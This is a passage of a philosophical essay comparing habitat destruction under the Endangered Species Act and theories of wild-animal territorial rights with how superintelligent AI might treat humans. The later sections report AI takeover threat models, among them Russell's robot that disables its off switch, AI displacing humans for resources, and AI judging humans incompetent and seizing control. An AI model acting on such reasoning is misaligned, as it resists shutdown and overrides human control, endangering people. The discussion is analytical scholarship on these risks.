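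Landowners and timber interests challenged the definition, but the Supreme Court upheld it in 1995 by six votes to three, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Habitat Modification and the Endangered Species Act*. The majority found it reasonable to read "harm" as covering habitat damage that kills or injures animals. It also reasoned that Congress would hardly have created permits for incidental takings if the Act forbade only deliberate ones.

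Justice Antonin Scalia argued in dissent that to take a wild animal has always meant to kill or capture it, and that the other nine verbs all fit this meaning, so "harm" should cover only acts "directed immediately and intentionally against a particular animal". He thought Congress had dealt with habitat elsewhere in the Act, by letting the government buy land and by forbidding federal agencies to destroy critical habitat.

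The government has now adopted his view. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended courts' practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws, and in April 2025 the Fish and Wildlife Service and the National Marine Fisheries Service proposed deleting the definition of "harm". They received about 358,000 comments and published the final rule in July 2026, and it took effect on 14 September. The agencies still describe habitat loss as a significant threat to many species but hold that the ban on taking animals doesn't cover it.

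On the day the rule took effect, the Fish and Wildlife Service's director, Brian Nesvik, sent staff a memo that went further. ABC News' *Trump administration allows inadvertent killing of endangered species* (2026) quotes him: "Felling a tree is not a take of the bats roosting in it". It becomes one only if someone fells the tree to kill or capture them. According to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Trump Administration Directive Would Allow Killing of Endangered Wildlife* (2026), staff must now look for an affirmative act, an intention directed at an animal, a direct and immediate effect, and a particular animal as the act's object. A ship that accidentally strikes a whale has therefore not taken it. The memo is hard to reconcile with the July rule, in which the two agencies' examples of incidental take included fishermen inevitably catching an endangered fish while pursuing another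 species. Dan Ashe, who ran the Service under President Obama, told reporters that the change frees people from responsibility even for consequences they can easily predict.

Environmental groups and 21 attorneys general have sued. Fortozo (2026) reports in *DOJ defends rule rescinding ‘harm’ definition* that on 7 October the Justice Department asked courts in California and South Carolina to decide four of the cases in its favour without a trial. The rule was still in force in mid-October.

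Scalia and the majority disagreed about what Congress meant by a word rather than about morality, but their readings show how much depends on intention. If AI systems applied Nesvik's standard to humans, they could knock down an occupied block of flats without having "taken" anyone, as long as they wanted only the land. Under the older rule they would need a permit, which they might get if they kept deaths to a minimum and the human species remained secure. Human criminal law is much stricter than either, and no court would excuse a demolition firm for knowingly flattening an occupied building just because it had no interest in the occupants.

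### The anthill in the way of the dam

Writers who fear AI often describe the danger as a side effect too. The best-known comparison comes from the physicist Stephen Hawking, in a 2015 Reddit Q&A. Someone in charge of a hydroelectric project, he wrote, is probably not an "evil ant-hater", but if an anthill is in the area to be flooded, that is too bad for the ants. The person in charge neither needs the ants nor minds them, and may not know they are there. Hawking did not want humanity to end up in the ants' position.

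The anthill analogy doesn't fit every feared outcome. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, warned that an AI might neither love nor hate people but still have other uses for their atoms. It would be using people as material, as the ivory hunter uses elephants, even though it bore them no malice. Stuart Russell has described a robot that disables its off switch because it can't fetch the coffee if someone turns it off. A more powerful system with similar reasoning might remove humans because they could interfere with its work, much as ranchers remove wolves. Both harms would involve direct agency in Quinn's sense, while draining the marsh involved little or none.

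Without changing their view of marshes, people who approve of habitat conversion could therefore condemn AI systems that harvested humans for their atoms. But the consistency argument concerns systems that would displace humans for land and energy, and the anthill comparison fits those. Humans may also exaggerate the difference between harm as a means and harm as a side effect. The philosopher Joshua Knobe found that people are more inclined to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who turns a runaway trolley away from a rare wildflower and onto a workman. Many people would say he meant to kill the workman, but would not say that of someone who made the same turn to save five lives. A resident who calls her own eviction deliberate and the herons' loss incidental may do so only because she objects to the first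 and not the second.

In both displacements, then, the harm is a side effect and not a means. The council and the systems both want a site, both foresee what will happen to those who live on it, and neither gains anything from their suffering. If double effect excuses one and not the other, the difference must come from its other conditions. Proportion could separate the two cases if a person's loss counts for much more than a heron's, but whether it does is again a question about moral status. The other possibility is that clearing the houses is wrong in itself, whatever the intention, because the land already belongs to the people on it. The council's defender would then have to explain why the herons had no similar claim to their site.

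## Territorial rights for wild animals

The simplest claim for the herons is that they were already living in the marsh when the council wanted it. People accept a similar claim for one another. A supermarket chain may be sure that it would get more out of a street corner than the couple whose house stands there, but it still has to make them an offer, and they can turn it down. The main alternative to the better-use principle is therefore that present occupants have a claim to their place that more productive users must respect. Someone who accepts this for every sentient occupant can condemn both draining the marsh and clearing the houses, so the consistency argument doesn't commit her to accepting displacement by AI. She must also condemn much of what farmers and builders have done to wild land.

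For wild animals to have a territorial right, their claim to a place has to be more than an interest that others weigh against their own. In *A Defense of Animal Citizens and Sovereigns*, Donaldson and Kymlicka (2013) borrow the philosopher Avery Kolers's distinction between "terrestrial cosmopolitanism", the view that anyone may move anywhere because nobody has a title that excludes others, and a right to place, which is a right to possess one particular place. They point out that Europeans used the first view to justify colonising the Americas. On that view, the interests of the people already living there counted for something, but the settlers were stronger and wanted the land badly. A council that weighs herons' interest in a marsh against its own interest in housing is in much the same position as the settlers.

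### Wild animal sovereignty

Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka developed the best-known version of this claim in their 2011 book *Zoopolis*. They hold that all sentient animals have a right not to be killed or harmed for human benefit, and that further rights depend on how animals live in relation to people. Domesticated animals are fellow citizens of a mixed society. Rats, crows and other animals that live among people without belonging to their society are "denizens", who may stay but have fewer rights and duties than citizens. Wild animals that live apart from people are sovereign over their territory.

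In GBS Schweiz's *Will Kymlicka on Animal Denizens and Foreigners in the Wilderness*, Kymlicka explains why wild animals could have sovereignty without a government. He thinks of rights as remedies, so he first asks what injustice a right should prevent. Humans take over wild animals' territory, settle on it and displace them. Sovereignty protects human peoples against this, and Donaldson and Kymlicka think animals may need the protection even more, because many can live only in very specific conditions. For example, being free to go anywhere in the world doesn't help a swift fox adapted to the short-grass prairie of Saskatchewan.

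Cormier and Rossi, in *The Problem of Predation in Zoopolis*, set out the argument in four steps.

1. Sovereignty is a tool for protecting a group's autonomy, which its members need in order to flourish.
2. A group counts as sovereign if giving it sovereignty would protect its members' interest in running their own lives on their territory.
3. Wild animals have this interest, because they are competent to manage their lives without human help.
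4. Humans should therefore treat wild animals much as one nation treats another, which includes limits on intervening.

To pass the test of competence in the third step, a community must have "the ability to respond to the challenges that a community faces" and provide a setting in which its members can grow and flourish, but it doesn't need laws or leaders.

Sovereignty in this sense would forbid any further building, road-making or mining in wild territory. Humans could keep their existing settlements, but they would have to stop polluting wild territory from outside, and their population could grow only as far as those settlements could sustain. If a catastrophe struck, humans could still help wild animals, and might have a duty to, as long as the help supported the animal community's independence and the animals didn't reject it. For example, humans could vaccinate a herd against a lethal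 epidemic, but they couldn't permanently supply it with food and contraceptives to prevent starvation, even if this harmed no animal.

Under these rules the council could not have drained the marsh, however many families needed homes. It would have had to house them on land people had already built on, which most towns could do at some expense. The rules are much harder on someone with no such land, like the farmer who clears half a hectare of forest because her children are hungry.

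### Whose territory it is

Cochrane (2013), in *Cosmozoopolis*, questions whether wild animals could be sovereign over the places where they live. A marsh may hold herons, frogs, pike and dragonflies, some of which eat the others. No single species can claim the marsh alone, and the whole mixture doesn't look like a political community, because many of its members live alone, few cooperate, and wild animals neither know nor respect borders. A group can run its own affairs only if it has affairs of its own, and Cochrane doubts that the cheetahs, gazelles, vultures and locusts of the African savannah have any as a group.

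Donaldson and Kymlicka reply that Cochrane has the order backwards. Sovereignty is a protection, and groups don't have to get on well to qualify for it. Human states often contain peoples who merely tolerate one another, and founders have often created a state so that somebody could exercise sovereignty. The animals of a habitat share a dependence on it. Vultures and hyenas clear away corpses that would spread disease, elephants open paths for other animals, and all of them would suffer if someone ploughed up the savannah. Donaldson and Kymlicka therefore assign sovereignty to habitats with many species, such as a reef or a watershed. They also think borders are less of a problem than Cochrane suggests, because animals' movements are predictable. Wildebeest follow the same paths through the wet and dry seasons, and governments already rely on such patterns when they plan conservation.

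This answers the objection for outside threats, since the frog and the heron both lose the marsh to the excavators, even though herons eat frogs. It fits less well with the test of competence. If people create the community by drawing a line around a habitat, it is hard to see how that community could be good or bad at looking after its members.

Donaldson and Kymlicka also complain that Cochrane offers wild animals only a promise that their interests will count. This is a little unfair, because he argues that every sentient animal has a right to live somewhere safe and secure, which for some species would mean tracts of wilderness. But Cochrane thinks that what this right requires in a particular case depends on all the interests at stake, whereas Donaldson and Kymlicka want a right whose requirements are fixed before any interests are weighed.

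### Suffering, predation and failed states

Horta (2013), in *Zoopolis, Intervention, and the State of Nature*, uses his argument about early deaths to dispute the claim that wild animals are competent. If he is right about those deaths, wild communities fail almost all their members. Horta compares them to failed states, which outsiders may have a duty to help. He thinks the help would have to change how nature works, since there was never a good period to restore.

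Cormier and Rossi show that species that take good care of their young also fare badly. By one estimate, predators kill between 51 and 82 percent of the 73,000 to 86,000 gazelles that join the Serengeti population each year. Another estimate is that chimpanzees in Gombe, Tanzania, kill between 15 and 35 percent of the red colobus monkeys there each year. Cormier and Rossi call this a permanent catastrophe and argue that a community isn't competent if it can't protect its members from such a catastrophe. They add that gazelles gain little by sharing sovereignty with the animals that eat them. A human minority in that position could secede, but gazelles can't. Humans might some day separate them from their predators in large sanctuaries and feed the predators artificial meat.

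Donaldson and Kymlicka answer that safety isn't all that matters. Murder rates in some countries are almost 100 times those in others, but nobody would let Japan take over Honduras to make Hondurans safer. Ending predation would require confining animals and controlling how they move and breed, which would turn nature into a zoo. And human societies fail other tests that wild animals pass, since they use up their own resources and then take their neighbours'. Cormier and Rossi reply that the scale of the killing matters, and that Honduras can reduce its murder rate, while gazelles have no prospect of organising a defence. If competence means keeping one's members alive, Cormier and Rossi have the stronger argument.

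They still agree that humans should leave wild animals alone for now, because people know too little about ecosystems to intervene on a large scale without a serious risk of doing more harm. Unlike sovereignty, this reason would no longer apply if people learned enough, and humans might then have a duty to protect gazelles from lions.

The dispute over predation concerns outsiders who come to help, so it has little bearing on the marsh, which the council wanted for housing. Horta himself says that invaders who seek their own benefit are entirely unlike rescuers. Donaldson and Kymlicka also point out that, even if some animals would have been better off never existing, it doesn't follow that they are better off being killed once they exist, and a bulldozer still harms them. This point applies only to the frogs alive on the day of the draining, so it doesn't rebut Tomasik's view that habitat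 loss is good because it prevents later generations from being born to suffer.

### Whether sovereignty is the right concept

In *Nonhuman animals and sovereignty*, Milburn (2016) tests the idea of competence with two invented states. On Rabbit Isle, stoats live by killing rabbits but never wipe them out. In Husbandria, human marauders do the same to human farmers. Like the rabbits, the farmers survive as a group from one generation to the next, but nobody would say that Husbandria was coping well and needed no help.

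Donaldson and Kymlicka accuse critics of this kind of hypocrisy, since human states kill billions of animals a year for food and nobody denies their sovereignty. Milburn quotes the philosopher Bernd Ladwig's answer that this "confounds humans' moral failures with animals' incapability to act morally". Humans can learn that their actions are wrong, and states respect one another's sovereignty partly because political communities can learn this too. Ladwig also observes that sovereignty gives human peoples room for their own identity, but Milburn doubts that this matters to animals in the same way.

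Ladwig's underlying complaint is that rights should follow interests. In *Animal Rights*, a companion paper on domesticated animals, Ladwig (2015) calls *Zoopolis* political in the wrong way because it departs from that rule. His approach would start with what a heron needs, which is presumably shallow water with fish and no interference from people. A right to those things needn't include a right to self-government. Donaldson and Kymlicka can accept much of this, because they also regard sovereignty as a tool for protecting interests. But they then have to show that it works better than other tools, since calling herons sovereign doesn't by itself strengthen their claim.

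Milburn explains more simply why humans should keep out of the marsh but don't have to police it. A wolf can't understand that killing might be wrong, so it doesn't violate a deer's rights by killing it, although the deer suffers just as much. Likewise, a beaver that floods a rabbit's burrow does the rabbit no injustice. Humans can understand that such acts might be wrong, so an engineer who floods the burrow may violate the rabbit's rights.

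### Property, protectorates and shared jurisdiction

Another philosopher, John Hadley, would give animals property rights instead of sovereignty. As Milburn describes his theory, animals have these rights in their territory because they need its natural goods. Humans may own the same land, and an appointed guardian represents the animals when someone wants to develop it. The marsh's guardian might have let the council build on the dry edge but insisted that it leave the water in place.

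Hadley's theory leaves open whether animals have any universal rights, so a legislature could adopt it without accepting the rest of *Zoopolis*. Milburn thinks a property right without wider protection would cause serious problems. For example, a rancher might have to leave the deer their valley but still be free to shoot them. In her 2020 book *Wildlife as Property Owners*, the legal scholar Karen Bradshaw also works with existing property law. She proposes that an area's wildlife own land through a trust, which human trustees would manage for the animals' benefit. Children and pets can already benefit from trusts they don't understand.

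In a separate paper from 2017, Milburn explores whether animals could acquire property in Locke's way, by mixing their labour with things. Without Locke's premise that God gave the earth to humans, it is hard to explain why a man's fence creates a title and a beaver's dam doesn't. Labour would give a heron title to its nest, and perhaps a beaver title to the pond behind its dam. The heron would have no title to the open water where it fishes, because it didn't make that water. Locke's requirement to leave enough and as good for others would help the heron more, and Donaldson and Kymlicka remark that wild animals meet this requirement better than humans do.

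Steve Cooke argues for habitat rights. According to The Animal Turn's *moral imagination and habitat rights*, he asks why a chimpanzee couldn't have rights when a company like McDonald's can. Milburn says Cooke would treat animals as property owners who may secede if others don't respect their property. Since animals can't declare independence, humans would have to act on their behalf.

In *Wild Animal Protectorates*, Hooley (2022) argues that talk of sovereign animal communities obscures how much human states must do to stop their own citizens from harming wild animals. He proposes treating these communities like small states under the protection of larger ones. This makes the governments that can arrest poachers and illegal loggers responsible for stopping them. The weakness of this model is that a protector can also be the main threat. The council that wanted the marsh would be a poor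 guardian of it unless a higher authority could overrule the council.

Another approach draws on Indigenous political thought, in which one community's authority over land doesn't have to exclude another's. *Indigenizing wild animal sovereignty* (Papadopoulos, 2022) builds on Shiri Pasternak's study of the Algonquins of Barriere Lake, whose chiefs owe their authority partly to what they know about the land. The chiefs learn from their elders where particular families have hunted and how many people each area can support. Pasternak calls this "Grounded Authority". Papadopoulos, who describes himself as a settler, suggests that wild animals could have it too, since they also know how to live off a place without exhausting it. The Algonquins learned some of their medicine by watching animals, such as moose, which treat their wounds with balsam fir.

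Papadopoulos has reasons for not simply transferring sovereignty to animals. Dinesh Wadiwel objects that humans would still make all the important decisions. Taiaiake Alfred, a writer from the Kahnawake First Nation, warns Indigenous peoples that sovereignty rests on a coercive western idea of power, and that communities which pursue it will stay dependent on the state. If peoples with lawyers and spokesmen can remain dependent, animals certainly can. But shared jurisdiction doesn't offer animals everything that *Zoopolis* does. The Algonquins hunt, so Papadopoulos has to explain how hunting can be compatible with respect. On this account, a heron might keep its marsh and still be killed for food.

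| Proposal | Who holds the right | What it covers | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donaldson and Kymlicka, following *Zoopolis* | All the animals of a habitat | Authority over the territory, with no new human settlement | Human states and institutions that represent the animals |
| Hadley | Animals living on a piece of land | Use of its natural goods, alongside human owners | Appointed guardians |
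| Bradshaw | The wildlife of an area | Land in a trust | Human trustees |
| Milburn on Locke | The animal that did the work | What it built or improved | Whoever enforces property law |
| Cooke | Wild animals as property holders | Their habitat, with a right to secede | Humans acting for them |
| Hooley | Animals in a protectorate | Protection from harm by humans | The protecting state |
| Papadopoulos | Every community that lives from the land | Shared use that leaves enough for others | Treaties and customs of respect |

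Enforcement, shown in the last column, is the weakest part of all seven proposals, because the humans who would enforce the rules could also gain by breaking them.

### Mule deer in Wyoming

Political philosophers have long asked why a people should have a right to its territory and why displacing a people harms it, but nearly all of them have treated wild animals as natural resources, like minerals. In the newest argument, *The territorial rights of wild animals* (2026), Castello tests that assumption using the case of mule deer in Wyoming.

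Mule deer live in herds that have used the same land for many generations. Older deer pass on knowledge of how to get along with each other, how to raise young safely, where to find food and how to return to the places where earlier generations gave birth. Castello describes the herds as having collective identities and cultures. He thinks a herd's knowledge depends on its familiar territory, because what an old doe knows about a pass or a spring is useful only while the deer can reach it.

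From this he argues that some wild animals have moral rights to live in the territory they are attached to, use its resources, and control their own fate, both as individuals and as groups. Humans therefore have duties to these animals, including not to displace them. Anyone planning a road, a fence, a housing estate, an energy project or a hunting policy would have to consider the deer's claims as well as human interests.

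On Castello's account, human states lose their claim to sole authority over the territory, but the deer don't gain exclusive title to it, and humans may go on living there alongside other animals. This suits animals whose territory includes a migration route. *Where the Deer and the Antelope Play* (Stoellinger, Albers et al., 2021) describes how mule deer and other big game in the American West migrate between winter and summer habitats, and how large parcels of private and public land have helped leave room for them. Giving the deer exclusive title to all that land would mean removing many ranchers, while a right to pass through and feed might require only lower fences and a gap between the houses.

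Sharing land is easy when the two uses are compatible, as grazing and migration often are. It is harder when a gas field would close the only route through a valley. If deer have a right to reside there, that right must stop the project or at least require a different site. Otherwise, the deer have only an interest that carries some weight. Castello's duty not to displace animals suggests the stronger protection. The council could have shared the marsh with the herons by building a few houses on stilts, but it couldn't have built six hundred homes there without displacing them.

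### Sharing a place without sharing a society

Donaldson and Kymlicka (2026), in *Scale Political*, also move away from the idea of separate territories. They now distinguish two kinds of political community. A society-based community consists of beings who live together under shared norms, such as a wolf pack, a country, or a human society with its domesticated animals. A place-based community consists of everyone who lives in a territory, whether or not they have anything else to do with one another. Wolves and waxwings that live in the same forest belong to one place-based community, though they share no society.

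This is a better answer to Cochrane than the one from 2013, because it doesn't require predators and prey to form a nation. The herons of a marsh can be a society with its own affairs, and the marsh can be a place that herons, frogs and people have to look after together.

Donaldson and Kymlicka take the idea of sharing from two treaties in the Great Lakes region, where they live. The Dish with One Spoon, between the Haudenosaunee and the Anishinaabe, treats the whole region as one dish from which human and animal peoples all eat, so each must leave enough for the rest. The Two Row Wampum, which they date to 1613, is between the Haudenosaunee and Dutch settlers. Its belt shows two vessels travelling down the same river, and neither side may try to steer the other's vessel. Together, the treaties are a possible model for how peoples could govern themselves without any of them owning the land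 outright. Settler states have violated both treaties, which is a reason to be wary of agreements that the stronger party can ignore.

Their main example is a corridor of rocky, lake-dotted land from Algonquin Park in Ontario to the Adirondack mountains in New York. Moose and wolves travel along it, millions of migrating birds stop there, and many species may need it to move north as the climate warms. Canada's busiest travel routes cross it, in a belt where half the country's people live, and Canada plans to build a high-speed railway through the same belt. No existing government's boundaries match the corridor, so nobody has the power to require the railway to leave animals a way through.

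A place-based authority for the corridor could insist on that without forbidding the railway. Donaldson and Kymlicka compare such an authority to a traditional commons, except that animals would be commoners with rights in the land instead of one of its resources. They expect these authorities to grow in the gaps between existing governments, a process they call "interstitial federalism", and they admit that those who benefit from the present arrangement will resist. *Interspecies Political Scales and the Question of Legitimacy*, a reply in the same journal, agrees that politics between species needs overlapping communities and shared sovereignty.

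How the animals would take part is less clear. On the podcast The Animal Turn, Kymlicka says that people should look for how animals say yes and no to human proposals. A herd that refuses to use a new underpass has said no fairly plainly, but it can do so only after people have built the underpass. Deer can't object to a railway that is still being planned. Humans would have to speak for them at that stage, and would face human commoners who wanted a faster train.

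### Evidence about place and culture

These arguments need evidence that particular animals depend on a particular place, not just on a type of habitat. Milburn doubts that most do. He writes that a European hedgehog would do equally well in suitable habitat in Britain or Canada, whereas someone who wants to live in England wouldn't accept an exact copy elsewhere. If herons are like hedgehogs, the council could have met their claim by creating an equally good marsh nearby and draining the old one only after the new one was full of fish.

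In a 2018 study in *Science*, Brett Jesmer and colleagues compared bighorn sheep and moose herds in the American West. Animals from long-established herds mostly migrated, but those that wildlife managers had moved to good, unfamiliar land mostly didn't at first. Their descendants learned to follow the fresh spring growth only over several decades. This supports Castello's view that herds hold knowledge about places that individuals can't simply take with them. It also shows that a herd can eventually build up such knowledge somewhere else, so a herd that loses its territory feeds less well for several generations but doesn't lose everything. The study didn't cover mule deer, and knowing where to eat is much less than having a collective identity.

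The claim that animals have politics also requires evidence of norms. Donaldson and Kymlicka test for a norm by asking whether members of a group sometimes break it. If no dog ever played too roughly, gentle play would be just a regular behaviour. But some dogs do, and they then apologise so that the game can go on, which suggests that dogs recognise a rule. Researchers have good evidence of complex societies in elephants and in sperm whales, whose groups can include as many as twenty thousand animals with shared patterns of calls. They know far less about most other species.

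Arguments from culture therefore leave out most wild animals. Frogs and cod, for example, learn nothing from their parents. Donaldson and Kymlicka concede that an interest in self-determination is more plausible in social animals that raise a few young with care. They would still protect frogs, because a frog needs its pond whether or not it has learned anything about the place. That reason applies to many more animals than culture does, but it supports a right to a suitable pond better than a right to the pond where the frog already lives.

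Adaptable animals also get little from a right to place. A gull that does as well on a supermarket roof as on a cliff has no strong claim to either. A right held only by present occupants doesn't help animals that people have already driven out. Elephants whose range became farmland a century ago would need a right to get land back, which is different from a right to stay.

Herons fall somewhere between the deer and the frogs. They nest in colonies and return to the marsh each spring, but they might easily switch to another stretch of shallow water. If young herons learn their way around the marsh from older ones, though, a new marsh across the county would be a poor substitute. By Castello's argument, the council needed to find out which is true before it sent in the excavators.

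## What territorial rights would give humans living beside stronger AI

If living in a place gives someone a claim to it, the AI systems aren't entitled to the town's site just because they would produce more with it. The residents only have to show that they live there and depend on the place, not that they outrank herons or that houses are worth more than processors. How much this protects them depends on the kind of right they have. Philosophers developed the main models for wild animals, so what each model would give humans living beside AI is an inference from its rules.

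### Four models with humans as the weaker party

| Model | What humans would keep | Who would decide disputes | What AI could still take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | Their territory and government | Both sides, under something like international law | Everything outside human territory |
| Protectorate | Their homes and local government | The protecting AI authority | Control of defence and outside relations |
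| Property held by a trustee | The land in the trust | The trustee and the courts | Whatever the deed leaves out |
| Overlapping jurisdiction | Residence, use of resources and a share in decisions | A joint authority | Room for its own projects on the same land |

Sovereignty would give humans the most. If AI systems were in our position and we were in that of wild animals, the rules of *Zoopolis* would forbid the systems to build anything new on human territory or to let pollution and waste heat drift across the border. The systems could multiply only as far as their existing sites could support them. Kymlicka told GBS Schweiz that sovereignty also stops outsiders from turning a people into a client state and gives it a secure position to negotiate trade from. Humans could make much more use of that than wild animals can. But if the systems broke the agreement, humans would need an ally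 strong enough to enforce it.

A protectorate addresses the problem that a treaty with one AI system doesn't bind others. Under a version of Hooley's model, an AI authority would be responsible for stopping other systems from clearing the town. If the authority itself tried to take the site, though, the residents would have nobody to appeal to.

Property rights look more promising for humans than for wild animals, because humans can understand contracts. A commenter in the forum discussion *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* (ASIs are artificial superintelligences) doubts that this would be enough, and asks whether humans could run a society that respected dogs' property rights when it would be so hard to confirm that a dog hadn't been cheated in a sale. Humans trading with far cleverer AIs might lose everything just as quickly, so the commenter suggests a basic income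 to keep their mistakes from ruining them permanently. A trustee could block bad sales only if it understood them, so it would probably have to be an AI too. Even if people kept their houses, AI systems could still buy the river they depend on.

Under overlapping jurisdiction, humans would have the rights that Castello claims for mule deer, which don't include a right to keep others out. AI systems could put processors under people's fields as long as they displaced nobody. *Castelló (2022) on Aussie Wild Animals* (2023) summarizes an earlier proposal for Australian wild animals that adds political representation and a right not to be property, but no right to secede. Under those terms, the human residents would permanently belong to a joint authority in which a million AI minds could outvote two thousand people, unless each community had a veto.

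### If AI systems judged humans incompetent

If sovereignty depends on competence, the argument for it could be used against humans. AI systems could compare human societies to failed states, as Horta does with wild animal communities, and cite wars, famines and murders. They might also set the standard very high. If they keep backups and never lose a member, a society in which everyone dies within about a century could look to them like a permanent catastrophe. They might then propose to take over managing human life for humans' own good, like Williams's pleasant aliens.

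Humans could borrow several replies from Donaldson and Kymlicka. They write that sovereignty is "not a prize" for running a group's affairs well, and that states may normally intervene in one another only to stop massive abuses such as genocide. Even then, outsiders should ask whether the people would welcome help, and whether they can stop the abuse without destroying the rest of the people's way of life. By these standards, AI systems could stop a massacre but couldn't take over a town just because its hospital was badly run. Donaldson and Kymlicka also warn that greedy states would use safety as a pretext, which is a good reason to distrust AI rescuers that want the site for computing.

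Kymlicka concedes that the argument for sovereignty is weak for species that can't care for most of their young. Humans can, so the concession does little to weaken their claim. He also allows that, after generations of domestication, the descendants of wild animals might be happy in a well-managed zoo, but he insists that the preferences that count are those of the animals alive now. By the same reasoning, AI systems would need the agreement of the present residents. They couldn't justify a takeover by predicting that the residents' great-grandchildren, raised under AI management, would be glad of it.

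One part of the theory gives AI systems a better case. Donaldson and Kymlicka cite the philosopher John Rawls's principle that no society may recklessly use up its own resources and then claim a neighbour's. They think outsiders may, and perhaps must, intervene to prevent this, and that most human societies constantly treat wild animals this way. AI systems could therefore have had just cause to stop the council from draining the marsh. But they would have been acting for the herons, and would not have gained a right to put processors there.

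### Staying in charge when AI would decide better

The dispute among AI executives in November 2026 was largely about competence. Mills reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. They reason that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than people can, refusing to hand over control is irrational or even unethical. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. He had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

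According to Castro, Amodei replied to the report by comparing the question to old arguments about autocracy, and said he would reject autocracy even if it made decisions more efficiently. He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. The Straits Times noted that he didn't address his earlier remarks, and Axios, which had published the report, stood by it.

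Under his distinction, the town could use AI to drive its ambulances and still elect its own council. The distinction is harder to apply to larger tasks. In a 2024 essay, Amodei described a possible economy in which AI systems hand out resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans. A system that decided every resident's income would be governing the town, even if people described its work as a task. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro also quotes, fears that people could soon stop understanding finance and politics altogether. They could then keep their houses and elections but have little control over what happened to them.

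The participants seem to think people want more than a place to live. Elon Musk repeated his view that humans beside superintelligence will be "like pet Labradors", which usually have comfortable homes. Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, objected that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents". His claim is close to Locke's premise, and it protects the human residents but not wild animals such as the herons. Executives and politicians have their own reasons for making such statements, which are therefore weak evidence of what the public wants. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey from earlier in the year, 57 percent of Americans opposed building a data center in their community. This is more direct evidence, though the survey was about land and electricity.

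### The Sun and other places where nobody lives

Occupancy also gives humans no claim to most of what AI might want. According to *On Eating the Sun*, an essay on the Sun as raw material for computers, the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of Earth. Nobody lives on the Sun, so if displacement is the only wrong, AI systems could take its energy, along with the other planets and the asteroids, without wronging anyone, as long as life on Earth could continue as before.

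Donaldson and Kymlicka's ban on harm from outside a territory matters because AI systems could make Earth uninhabitable without touching it. They might surround the Sun with energy collectors, an arrangement called a Dyson sphere, and leave the planet in the dark. A right to live on Earth would then be worthless, just as a right to a marsh is worthless if someone diverts the stream that feeds it. The ban would plausibly cover the light that reaches Earth, about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output, but it wouldn't cover the rest.

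Humans would need a different principle to claim part of the rest, such as equal shares or Locke's requirement to leave enough and as good for others. They might have trouble invoking either, given how little land they have left for wild animals. On Earth, though, recognising the territory of animals such as herons and whales would help humans, because much less of the planet would be free for AI systems to take. If only people could occupy land, AI systems would be allowed to take every forest and ocean where no people live.

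A commenter on *On Eating the Sun* expects that any roughly democratic system would leave the Sun alone, because most people would want to keep living on Earth and many would want children. This assumes humans would still have the deciding vote.

### Whether AI would leave humans a small share

Even if humans have these rights, AI systems might ignore them. Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little* argues that superintelligent AI won't leave Earth alone just because it has the rest of the Solar System, as some people expect. He compares this to expecting the billionaire Bernard Arnault to give you $77 because he has $170 billion. That is the same fraction of his wealth as Earth's share of the Sun's light. Arnault could easily afford to give you the money, but he won't unless he wants to.

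Yudkowsky also doubts that humans could pay for their sunlight through trade. Economists have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In his example, one country needs 26 hours of labour to make 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and the other needs 50. If each makes more of what it is relatively good at and they trade, they need only 25 and 45. But this calculation assumes that both countries go on existing, so it doesn't show that the stronger one gains more by trading with its neighbour than by taking its land. European settlers could have traded with Native Americans and left them their land, but the land was often worth more to the settlers than the trade.

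Yudkowsky says he is refuting only the claim that the Solar System's size would protect humans from AI that doesn't care about them. If the AI did care, he adds, the size would hardly matter. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would sustain everyone, a tiny fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

The main reply is that AI might care slightly about humans. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, makes it in the comments on Nate Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?* Christiano guesses that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by only one part in a billion to one part in a trillion, so even a very weak preference for sparing them could be enough for it to do so. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting nature, or on respecting gods they don't believe in. He still thinks an AI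 takeover has roughly a 50 percent chance of killing billions. He considers war between AI systems the most likely cause, because a system that needs to grow quickly to win might lose if it delayed even briefly.

Another reply, from the forum discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, is that humans would be asking to keep something they already have. Suppose Arnault had seized a company that earned its founder $77 a year, built it into a fortune and then refused the founder a $77 pension. Most people would find that much worse than ignoring a stranger's request for money. This reply repeats the occupancy claim, which is a good reason why AI systems ought to spare Earth but would influence only systems that already respected prior claims.

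Soares concedes that an AI might well care a little about something like humans, but he doubts that this would save them. In "Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?", part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Yudkowsky write that even people who love nature might remove agonizing parasites from it if they could. An AI that wanted to preserve humans might likewise edit them to suit its other preferences. People who hope to redesign gazelles' lives for the gazelles' own good can't easily dismiss this as far-fetched.

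An AI that cared slightly about humans might also save them without saving their territory. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that if misaligned AI took over, about half of all people would die in expectation, with a 25 percent chance of extinction. Preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's eventual resources, but keeping humans alive in a shelter would take even less. An AI that cared very little about humans might therefore boil the oceans and keep them in the shelter.

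In *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, Van Belle (2026) suggests principles that a sentient superintelligence might hold. He is highly confident in two that are in tension. One is to treat weaker beings as one hopes stronger ones will treat oneself, and the other is to give less sentient species fewer resources. Together they might produce something like a nature reserve, where humans are treated decently but get a small share of resources. Van Belle acknowledges that he has no empirical evidence for any of his principles.

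Real wildlife reserves are the closest thing to such evidence, and they give Christiano some support. The share of the world's land that humans protect is more than a hundred million times the one-billionth share that an AI might have to give up to spare humans. Earth has about 0.2 percent of the mass of the Solar System's planets, so AI systems that spared it would give up a much smaller share than humans already do. But humans are only one example of a powerful species, and AI systems may not resemble them in this respect.

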